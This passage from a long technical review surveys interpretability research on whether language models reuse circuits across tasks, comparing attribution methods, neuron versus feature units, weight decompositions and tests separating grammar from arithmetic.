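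The MLP blocks also make it hard to build a matched random control. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for addition contain all 28 MLP blocks, so a control drawn from outside the circuit can contain only attention heads. Removing heads alone probably does less harm, so the necessity score of 0.56 may be too high. The neuron circuits don't have this problem because they are a much smaller share of the model, averaging 2,242 of about 240,000 neurons in Gemma 2 2B.

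Neurons may be the wrong small unit, since many respond to a mixture of things. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the tests on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Circuits made of features were only slightly more consistent in this model. Mean reuse was 17%, compared with 9% for neurons and at least 91% for components on every task. Most of the improvement came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Features were about as specific as neurons; the gap was 28% of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 30% for neurons. The feature circuits had only a tenth as many parts. Autoencoders with four times as many features did not raise reuse on the three tasks they checked.

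### Addition and indirect objects

Two results from the indirect-object task differ from the averages over six tasks. Removing the neurons that recur across examples left accuracy unchanged. Removing the 256 recurring features in Gemma 2 2B had no effect either, and the model still chose the right name every time. But when Li and Subramani removed the top features for each sentence separately, the right name became at least 160,000 times less likely (a fall of 12 to 20 in its log-probability). They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. The model could be following the same procedure each time with different features for "Mary" and "John", so low feature reuse does not show that it solves each sentence differently.

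Of the six tasks, only addition had components that were fairly specific to it. Li and Subramani split each pair of task circuits into shared parts and parts unique to one task, this time keeping only components that appeared in every example. For the other five tasks, removing the shared parts did the most damage, and removing the parts unique to one task harmed other tasks about as much as that task. Removing the parts unique to addition cut the model's accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The near-zero average gap therefore does not hold for every part of every circuit.

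The results for true-or-false logic are less informative. The task's component circuits were consistent but hardly necessary, and several models started not far above chance, so they had little accuracy to lose.

To see what the shared parts do, Li and Subramani looked at the 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads that appear in all six EAP-IG circuits of Llama-3.2-3B. One head directs 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. Another directs 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt and seems to pick out whatever matters there, such as digits in addition and names in the indirect-object sentences. The third divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and attends unusually strongly to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These look like general-purpose roles, although the only evidence is where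 the heads attend on 16 prompts per task. Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks.

### Why two methods find different circuits

The two attribution methods often identify different components as important. Their circuits for the same task overlap by 0.23 on average, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average. This can happen because a circuit reflects both what the model uses and what the method tends to score highly, and two EAP-IG circuits share the method's tendencies even when the tasks are unrelated.

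An invented example gives overlaps close to the real figures. Suppose every circuit has 24 parts, and EAP-IG always selects the same 17 MLP blocks plus 7 heads that depend on the task. The circuits for two unrelated tasks then share 17 of 31 parts, an overlap of 0.55. Suppose RelP selects 2 of those blocks and 22 heads. Even if its heads include all 7 that EAP-IG found for the same task, the two circuits share only 9 of 39 parts, an overlap of 0.23.

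The real methods do tend to select different parts. MLP blocks are about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but make up as much as 41% of an EAP-IG circuit at this size, and EAP-IG selects more parts from early layers than RelP does. RelP treats each head's attention pattern as fixed while it computes sensitivities, so it does not count the effect a part has by changing where a later head attends. The indirect-object circuit contains a class of heads that work only in this way.

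Both methods show the same contrast between components and neurons, so that finding is more secure than any particular list of parts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that each of several widely used methods can, on its own, find multiple good circuits for the same task, with little overlap between them.

### Different circuits that behave alike

The interchangeable circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* come from a task with a fixed rule. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model has to continue with D. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency levels and a mixture. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, running the search three times for each model and kind of input.

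In the largest model, circuits for different frequencies had an average overlap of 0.37, close to the 0.39 overlap between repeated searches at the same frequency. The low overlap between frequencies is therefore weak evidence of specialisation. The researchers then took the connections that appeared at only one frequency and added them to the core common to all the circuits. Depending on the model, this improved accuracy at other frequencies by 81–97% as much as at the frequency where they had found the connections. In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common core lacked.

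This test's result also depends on whether researchers keep whole components or only the selected connections. Keeping whole components preserves all their other connections. This raised the common core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, enough to make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

To check that the test can detect a difference when one exists, the researchers also built a case with two real mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. One cue means the model has to copy its answer from the prompt, and the other means it has to ignore the prompt and recall an answer it memorised in training. The capital-city example involves a similar choice between following the novel and using the model's own knowledge. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying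 and spared recall, while removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

In these six models, circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. One token can therefore switch a model between largely separate circuits. But these were four-layer models trained for the study, and the researchers had selected them because their circuits were separate.

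Circuits for variants of a task can also behave differently in a larger, pretrained model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different versions of the same task and finds that their average overlaps range from 0.30 to 0.66 and that some fail when swapped. On a task where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct must keep track of which things go together, one version's own circuit scored 93% for how well it reproduced the full model, while a circuit from another version scored 39%. Swapping in the opposite direction lowered the score by only 12 points. Researchers therefore need to test transfer in both directions before calling two circuits interchangeable.

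### Shared algorithm or general infrastructure?

Researchers had earlier made the opposite inference, from shared parts to a shared algorithm. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Medium with one about coloured objects. A prompt for the second task might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then end with a question about the pencil's colour. The two circuits contained 32 different attention heads, 25 of which were in both. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to guide a final group of heads that copy the answer. The main difference is that the indirect-object circuit steers the copying heads away from the wrong name, while the coloured-objects circuit steers them towards the right colour.

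GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The heads that steer attention away from the repeated name in the indirect-object task were also active on this task, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads and one related head to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The copying heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This is better evidence for a common mechanism than overlap alone, because the experiment tests how the parts of the circuit affect one another. It shows that these heads can do the same job in both tasks, but they normally don't do it on the colour task, and the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong.

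Li and Subramani object that shared parts may be parts that every task needs. Component circuits for addition and science questions also overlap, though these tasks have no obvious algorithm in common. Overlap between related tasks is therefore informative only if it exceeds the overlap between unrelated ones. The objection applies less directly to Merullo and colleagues, who compared only attention heads and so left out the MLP blocks that dominate the core in Llama-3.2-3B. They also note that a circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 Small shares essentially no heads with the model's indirect-object circuit.

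Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, looked for reuse among neurons instead. They trained a model with 58 million parameters to edit strings in ten ways, such as copying, reversing, or swapping the first and last symbols. Most pairs of circuits had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. This is weaker evidence of reuse for the larger circuits, because larger sets overlap more by chance. The largest circuit contained 39% of the model's neuron activations, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.24.

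Mondorf and colleagues' tests of behaviour are more informative. They ran each task with only another task's circuit intact, an approach that *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also uses. The circuits for repeating and swapping could copy a string, but the copying circuit could not do their tasks. On swapping, it scored 0.64 for how closely it matched the full model, but only 0.01 on the symbols where swapping and copying give different answers. The first score was high only because the two tasks mostly have the same output. They also merged the circuits for repeating and reversing a string. The merged circuit could repeat just the last symbol with 78% accuracy, although neither circuit could do this alone. Parts of one circuit can evidently work with parts of another, but merging sometimes worsened performance on the original tasks.

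Two sets of heads can also overlap more than chance would predict without the overlap explaining either behaviour. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes searches for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of people with conditions such as aphasia. The sets found on two different tasks shared more heads than expected by chance. But in all seven pairs with shared heads, removing only those heads did not produce the impairment on either task.

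Even when shared parts affect both tasks, the reason may be that the tasks require the same form of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds that parts selected on one task partly carry over to another, but notes that both tasks end in "yes" or "no". The shared parts might weigh evidence, or they might only prepare a yes-or-no answer. A similar doubt applies to Li and Subramani's multiple-choice tasks, whose RelP circuits have especially high overlap. Comparing tasks that need the same reasoning but different forms of answer would help separate these explanations.

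Two tasks might share a component without sharing any computation, because an MLP block holds many features and each task can use different ones. The neuron results fit this explanation, since most of the overlap between tasks disappears when smaller parts are compared. Different components might also do the same work. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that the most important heads and neurons differ greatly across six kinds of instruction in Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, but it concludes that the models follow the same general sequence of steps for all six.

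Li and Subramani also respond to their own worry about low specificity by suggesting that training may favour parts that support many behaviours, and that this may be what allows a model to generalise. A model can answer questions about an unseen passage only if the way it finds and combines information does not depend on that passage. A shared core would then be worth studying for its own sake, and would fit the hypothesis of shared machinery under small gates.

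There is little direct evidence so far that more reuse means better generalisation. Li and Subramani measured consistency during the training of another model, OLMo-2-1B. The share of components that recurred across examples was highest in the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens, then declined. For most of training, the model was close to guessing on addition and the multiple-choice tasks, so its components could recur across examples before it had learned those tasks.

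## How the answer depends on the unit of analysis

Li and Subramani's circuits were fairly specific to their tasks when made of neurons, but barely specific when made of whole components. Whether a network looks modular therefore depends partly on how researchers divide it up. They have also tried dividing networks into directions inside a single component, subspaces learned from data, and pieces of the weights.

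### What one neuron does

In most recent language models, an MLP neuron takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them. One reading mostly turns the neuron on or off, and the other sets the size and sign of its activation. The neuron then adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream:

contribution = *a*(*x*) · *w*

Here *a*(*x*) is the activation on input *x*, and *w* is fixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore interpret a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. The activation can be positive or negative, so a neuron can add or subtract *w*. Researchers call these two cases the neuron's poles and often describe them separately.

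Many researchers stopped using single neurons as the unit of analysis because these seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues described a possible explanation, superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so unrelated features have to share them.

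Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the circuit first used to argue for superposition. In that circuit, part of an image model called InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this was a misdiagnosis, pointing out that no later neuron takes that combination as input, so the network was not storing the feature there.

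Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer could be interpreted, either. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Across versions of the improved model that spanned a 300-fold range in size, neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, smaller versions used one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions divided them among several neurons.

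Cammarata's estimate for language models is rougher. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used weaker tools and an older model.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses alongside its old ones during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron a mixture of unrelated things.

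The disagreement is about why things share a neuron. If superposition is the cause, they should be unrelated, whereas Cammarata expects them to be closely related. But a person can link almost any two things in enough steps, so a count of "related" uses depends on who is counting. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the definition of "one thing" and on how many weak activations the audit includes.

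### Testing descriptions of neurons

A description that predicts what a neuron will do is better evidence than one that only sounds right. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tested such descriptions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, each MLP block consists of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

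The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass through the model. This raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier parts of the model drove each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one group with far more causal effect than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare second use connected with tornadoes.

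AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was ablated, this simulation undid 73% of the damage that any simulation could undo. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description that mentions Colorado will distinguish a passage about Denver from a recipe even if the neuron responds to every western state. The simulation is a harder test, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

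*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of what activates it does not mention the name. Across the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

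### How many neurons a model needs

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, accepts that a model can do without most of its neurons on any one token but doubts that this makes the model simple. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense models (those that are not mixture-of-experts), by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

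Keeping all of a model's predictions nearly intact takes 286,000 contributions for one token, which is too many to explain much even when each is readable. A single behaviour may need far fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. They also report that neuron circuits are as sparse as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Li and Subramani found much smaller circuits with features than with neurons, but they selected parts by a fixed rule rather than looking for the smallest circuit that works.

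The reply also questions how far the results from the experts reflect the neurons themselves. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens first. This check has not yet been run on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

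Another reply is that the descriptions may not hold for other kinds of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises the cases of patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and attempts to get round a model's safety training. This matters especially for triggers, since many are rare or odd. A neuron that responds to Colorado in ordinary text could have another role in a prompt unlike the test passages, and a high average score would not reveal it.

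### Directions inside one head

An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it looks and another that determines what it copies. Each set amounts to a matrix, and a standard piece of algebra called singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple terms. For the copying matrix and an input vector *x*, this gives

output = *σ*₁(*v*₁ · *x*)*u*₁ + *σ*₂(*v*₂ · *x*)*u*₂ + …

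Each term takes the input's component along one direction, *v*, multiplies it by a strength, *σ*, and outputs the result along another direction, *u*. The *v* directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the *u* directions. If an input lies entirely along *v*₁, only the first term produces output, so deleting the second changes nothing. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 internal dimensions, so its copying matrix has at most 64 of these terms, apart from constant terms.

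Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used this decomposition to look for separate functions within heads and MLP blocks. They gave each term a number *m* between 0 and 1. At 1, the term receives its normal input, and at 0 it receives the input from an altered prompt with a different answer. (They treat the matrices that control attention slightly differently, since mixing two inputs there would distort where the head looks.) They then adjusted all these numbers to minimise

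difference from the original model's predictions + *λ* × sum of the *m* values

The first part favours keeping whatever the task needs, and the second, weighted by *λ*, favours dropping everything else. On the indirect-object task, the masks kept a small share of the directions while closely reproducing the model's predictions. The Name Mover heads in that circuit contained several overlapping functions along different directions. On a task about gendered pronouns, some directions consistently raised the score of "he" or "she", and the researchers could change the model's prediction by scaling them.

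*Talking Heads* (2024) had earlier applied the same algebra to communication between heads in different layers. Using only the weights, it predicted interactions that researchers had already found by other means. Changes to the model based on this analysis improved its recall of items from an artificial laundry list, often by more than 20%.

Every matrix, even one of random numbers, has such a decomposition, so the decomposition alone is not evidence of separate functions. If two terms also have nearly equal strengths, there is little algebraic reason to prefer their directions to a rotated pair. The evidence comes from the masks, which show that a few directions are sufficient for a task. They do not show whether other tasks also use those directions. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the computations are compact but distributed, with overlapping functions, and not strictly modular.

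### Subspaces learned from data

Singular value decomposition finds directions from the weights, whatever the researcher hopes to separate. Saha and colleagues start from two functions and search for a way to pull them apart. They multiply a layer's activation vector by a matrix *Q* and divide the result into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B, and one for everything else. They compare three kinds of matrix:

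- A permutation only reorders the coordinates, so it works only if each function already has its own.
- An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the space, which mixes coordinates but preserves all lengths and angles.
- An invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the space, so it can separate directions that are not at right angles.

They first tried this on small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to say which of two stimuli was stronger. To measure double dissociation, they deleted each block in turn at every processing step and scored how selectively this damaged its task. In networks with one type of activation function, even deleting chosen neurons scored 0.59. In networks with another type, deleting neurons scored 0.00, while the best permutation scored 0.08, a rotation 0.37 and an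 invertible matrix 0.47. Networks of this second type therefore have separable functions that no selection of neurons would reveal.

For language models, the two functions were syntax and semantics. The training data paired each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that has the same grammatical form but different words. "The dog chased the ball", for example, could go with "The dog ran after the ball" and with "The nurse opened the door". Training brought paraphrases close together in the semantic block and sentences of the same form close together in the syntactic block. In the test, each block had to pick out the right kind of partner for new sentences. The syntax score is

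(*success of syntactic block* − *success of semantic block*) / *success of syntactic block*

where success means finding the partner with the same grammatical form. If the syntactic block succeeds 80% of the time and the semantic block 10%, the score is 0.875. The semantics score reverses the roles. These are the scores when only the closest match counts:

| Transformation | Syntax score | Semantics score |
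|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The paper's caption attributes the scores to Pythia 410M, but its text attributes them to GPT-2 XL. Most of the gain comes from allowing rotation. Also allowing skew raises the syntax score a little and leaves the semantics score about the same. The semantics scores are easier to achieve than they look, because paraphrases tend to share words. The poor result for permutations doesn't contradict Goodfire's claims, because the coordinates here are those of a layer's output, averaged over the sentence, not MLP neurons.

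### Can a flexible map find modules anywhere?

An invertible matrix can give two properties separate coordinates whenever they can be read along two different directions. A researcher can simply make those directions two rows of the matrix. Setting the first coordinate to zero and transforming back then leaves the reading of the second exactly as it was, by algebra alone. The nearer the two directions are to each other, the more the matrix has to magnify small differences. If the rows have length 1 and the directions are an angle *θ* apart, the ratio between the matrix's largest and smallest stretch is

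*κ* = cot(*θ*/2)

*κ* is 1 at right angles, 1.7 at 60 degrees and about 115 at 1 degree. Saha and colleagues put an upper limit on *κ*, which rules out the smallest angles but still permits many others. Their training method assigns the two functions to different blocks from the start, so the existence of two blocks is not a finding.

In image models, their method usually separated an image's content from its style, but in the ResNet family it recovered style poorly whatever matrix they used. They conclude from control experiments that the maps reveal structure already present in the network.

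A strict control for language models would repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy with random weights. Such a copy still carries much information about its input, so if it scored as well as the trained model, the scores would reflect the sentences and the search rather than anything the model had learned. Another control would use two tasks known to share a computation, where a sound method should fail.

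The most direct test is to delete a block and let the rest of the model run. If the syntactic block is a module, the model should start making grammatical errors while still getting the meaning right. Saha and colleagues ran this kind of test only on the recurrent networks, and they list behavioural tests as a next step for the other models. For language models, they have therefore shown that syntax and semantics can be read separately, but not that the model uses them separately.

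### Taking the weights apart

Activations show what a network represents on an input, but the weights do the computing. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore divide up the weights, with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition:

1. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads along one direction and writes along another, as in singular value decomposition, but there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and they need not be at right angles. A leftover term makes the sum equal the original matrix exactly.
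2. For every input, a learned function estimates how much each piece matters to the output.
3. They switch off the pieces that seem not to matter, fully or partly, in combinations that a search algorithm has chosen to do the most damage.
4. Training adjusts the pieces and the estimates so that the output changes as little as possible and each input needs as few pieces as possible.
5. Pieces that work together can then be grouped into larger components, although the researchers found that most made sense alone.

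Singular value decomposition analyses one matrix at a time, whereas this method also accounts for how the rest of the network uses the matrix's output.

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In one attention layer, they found a piece that is active on some forms of verbs like "is". It interacts with two pieces that act on earlier tokens, and together with one of them it detects the word "it" followed by such a verb. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features of transcoders, the learned stand-ins for MLP blocks that attribution graphs use. They also showed less feature splitting, where a larger dictionary breaks one feature into many narrow ones. The researchers also rewrote by hand some of the weights the model uses to predict words for emotions, and its predictions changed as intended.

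The method assumes a weak form of modularity, in which a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. A piece that is inactive on most inputs may still contribute to dozens of tasks, so a successful decomposition doesn't necessarily produce modules in the stronger sense.

The results bear on the dispute over neurons. Linsefors (2026) notes in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the method found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there are MLP neurons, which would be surprising if the neurons stored many extra features. Linsefors still expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, where it is needed much more. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons even if the connections between them remain hard to interpret.

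### Interference weights

Suppose a researcher has a perfect list of features and wants to know how they are connected. The direct connection from one feature to another, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. When directions overlap, unrelated features also have nonzero virtual weights.

The earlier example of three arrows at 120 degrees shows how this happens. A circuit that only has to pass each feature on unchanged needs three connections of strength 1, one from each feature to itself. But the dot product between any two different arrows is −½, so the network also has six connections of strength −½ that serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study networks of this kind in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and call the unwanted connections interference weights. Here they are smaller in size than the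 useful ones, so a threshold on size would remove them. In a more complicated toy network, the two kinds overlap in size and a threshold cannot separate them.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports the same problem in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". However, the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. No single path through the model ranks "E" first. The top-scoring token is "Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" through attention and "ATION" through the MLP block, but "E" scores fairly well on all three and has the highest total.

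The researchers measured how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions and whether those changes make the predictions better or worse. Useful and harmful weights occurred at every size, but the weights with the most effect on the predictions were overwhelmingly useful. A weight's effect is therefore a much better guide to its usefulness than its size. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3.

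Even so, the model did not reduce to a short list of connections. It has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights, tens of millions of which are useful. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of features would give a shorter list. Attribution graphs avoid much of the problem because each covers a single prompt, which leaves out connections between features that never occur together. Interference also makes virtual weights a poor guide to modularity, because two groups of features could have many strong connections between them and still hardly ever affect each other on real text.

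### Readable parts that are not modules

A part of a model can be readable without being a module, and factual recall is the clearest example. Shone and Dunlap found that a researcher usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls the fact through several paths at once.

An invented example shows how this could apply to the question about Australia. Suppose "Canberra" leads "Sydney" by 3 in the logits, and thirty neurons each contribute 0.1 to that lead. Some stand for Australia, some for capital cities and some for government. A person could interpret each one, but removing any one would only reduce the lead to 2.9, and removing twenty-nine would still leave "Canberra" slightly ahead. The neurons for Australia would also be active in questions about kangaroos, so removing them would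 harm the answers to those questions too. No small set of neurons would be dedicated to this fact, even though each neuron involved is easy to understand. The real neuron that adds "John" is similar, since it contributes to one fact about software and another about the Bible and is not specific to either.

The reverse also happened in the recurrent networks where deleting chosen neurons scored 0.00: Saha and colleagues could impair one task and largely spare the other by deleting a subspace. So a good description of a neuron is a reason to test it as part of an override, but only an intervention can show whether the override depends on it and whether other behaviours do too.

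## Separating whole abilities such as grammar and arithmetic

Some people with brain damage have lost most of their grammar but can still do sums with several nested steps. Evidence like this has led many neuroscientists to conclude that the brain has a language network separate from the regions for arithmetic and reasoning, although others dispute how separate they are. Researchers have asked whether language models are organised in the same way. Grammar covers many tasks, so if a model has a grammar module, those tasks should share parts of the model that arithmetic does not need.

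### Formal and functional language skills

In 2024, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal language skills, which are needed to get the form of language right, from functional ones, such as using language to reason or recall facts. They suggested that models might be better at functional tasks if the two kinds of skill were as separate as they are in the brain. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for this separation in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

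The formal tasks were making a verb agree with its subject, choosing "he" or "she", choosing "never" or "ever", naming the category something belongs to, and forming the plural of an invented word. The functional tasks were completing the indirect-object sentences, answering questions about coloured objects, tracking which box holds which item, picking a plausible end year for a war, and recalling capital cities.

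For each task, the researchers ranked the connections between components by estimated effect and kept just enough of them to preserve 85% of the model's performance. The agreement circuit averaged 0.7% of a model's connections, and the coloured-objects circuit 3%. They then measured how far the circuits overlap and how well each one performs the other tasks, using a score called faithfulness:

*faithfulness* = (score with only the circuit intact − score on an altered prompt) / (score of the full model − score on an altered prompt)

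To test a circuit, researchers set every connection outside it to the value that connection has on an altered prompt. The alteration changes the correct answer, for example by replacing "the keys" with "the key". A circuit scores 1 if it does the task as well as the full model and 0 if it contributes nothing.

| Pairs of tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
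| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Two random circuits with 2% of the connections each would overlap by about 0.01, so these overlaps are well above chance. But formal circuits overlap with each other only slightly more than with functional ones, and a shared grammar region would make that difference larger.

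The faithfulness scores fit a division better. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group, and the grouping was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or of neurons. But a formal circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, so most of what each formal task requires lies outside the others' circuits.

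Every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks, and most of the connections common to all tasks ran from one MLP block to another. These shared connections may partly reflect the attribution method, EAP-IG, which also favoured MLP blocks in Li and Subramani's comparison. Leaving out the shared connections reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Circuits for two tasks without sentences, symbolic sums and repeating a random token, still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal circuits, so the overlap doesn't arise just because the functional tasks are written in English.

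### Language and arithmetic

A circuit identified as doing arithmetic might instead be a circuit for reading digits. To test this, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (October 2026) compares circuits for the same sums written in digits and in words, along with circuits for eight other tasks, in five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit consists of the top 2.5% of connections.

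In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums written in words scored 0.61 on sums written in digits, about the same as the digit circuit (0.60), so the circuit does not depend on digits. However, a circuit for spelling out a sum without calculating it also scored 0.48 on sums written in digits. The researchers suspect that fixing the circuit size at 2.5% left room in the spelling circuits for connections that spelling doesn't need. When they kept only enough connections for each circuit to score 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits did worse on other tasks.

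The scores for three of the tasks in Qwen3-8B show how far language and arithmetic come apart:

| Circuit left intact | Sums | Verb agreement | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic circuit is useless for agreement and nearly useless for categories, but the two language circuits recover 40% and 48% of what it achieves on sums. The category circuit does better on sums than on agreement, although categories and agreement are both supposed to be linguistic. The paper concludes that language and arithmetic circuits are largely separate, but in this model the evidence is much stronger when the arithmetic circuit is tested on language than when the language circuits are tested on sums. The language circuits may include general-purpose parts that sums also need. In Gemma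 2 2B the separation holds in both directions, with the agreement circuit scoring 0.02 on sums and the arithmetic circuit scoring −0.14 on agreement.

The study also looked for a shared mechanism where one seemed most likely, in the nested structure found in both sentences and sums, as in "(many students) study" and "6 + (2 × 5)". In one task, the model had to identify the main word of the inner phrase, and in the other, the part of the sum to calculate first. In Qwen3-8B, each circuit did poorly on the other task, with scores of 0.14 and 0.18, compared with 0.69 and 0.57 for the tasks' own circuits. This is evidence against a shared mechanism for nesting.

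However, the ordinary arithmetic circuit was also poor at finding the first step of a sum, scoring 0.36, hardly better than the verb-agreement circuit's 0.31. The researchers suggest that models may rely on memorised results and rules of thumb instead of working through a sum step by step as people do. If so, the absence of a shared mechanism might reflect how models do arithmetic more than how they handle grammar.

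### Grouping neurons without labels

Both of these studies started from abilities that the researchers had chosen. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead let an algorithm propose the groups. They recorded how active each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models was on each of a varied set of texts. The algorithm then divided the neurons into *K* groups and the texts into *K* matching groups, looking for the division with the highest value of

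*average activity within matching groups* × *balance*

where

*balance* = *K* / (sum over groups of 1 / (number of neurons × number of texts))

The second factor, balance, keeps the algorithm from putting nearly everything into one group. Two groups of 50 neuron–text pairs have a balance of 50, while groups of 99 and 1 have a balance of about 2. The algorithm starts from a rough grouping and moves each neuron to the group where it raises the total most. It then does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

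The resulting groups are easy to name. With 10 groups in the 3-billion-parameter model, one was most active on programming. With 20, the programming group split into narrower ones for debugging and systems software. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier using only the average activity of 15 groups identified a new text's category, such as maths or translation, 82% of the time. Its accuracy was 79% with groups from *k*-means, a standard clustering method.

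This shows that neurons tend to be active together on texts of the same kind, but not that the groups are modules. The algorithm has to put every neuron in exactly one group, so it would produce groups with no shared neurons even in a network where every neuron served several abilities. Yu and colleagues describe this rule as a simplification that captures a neuron's main function. They also set the number of groups, *K*, in advance, so the split of programming into finer topics may reflect the larger *K* rather than a hierarchy in the model. The classifier is only a probe, so its success is not causal evidence. If the programming group is a module, switching it off should impair programming but not translation.

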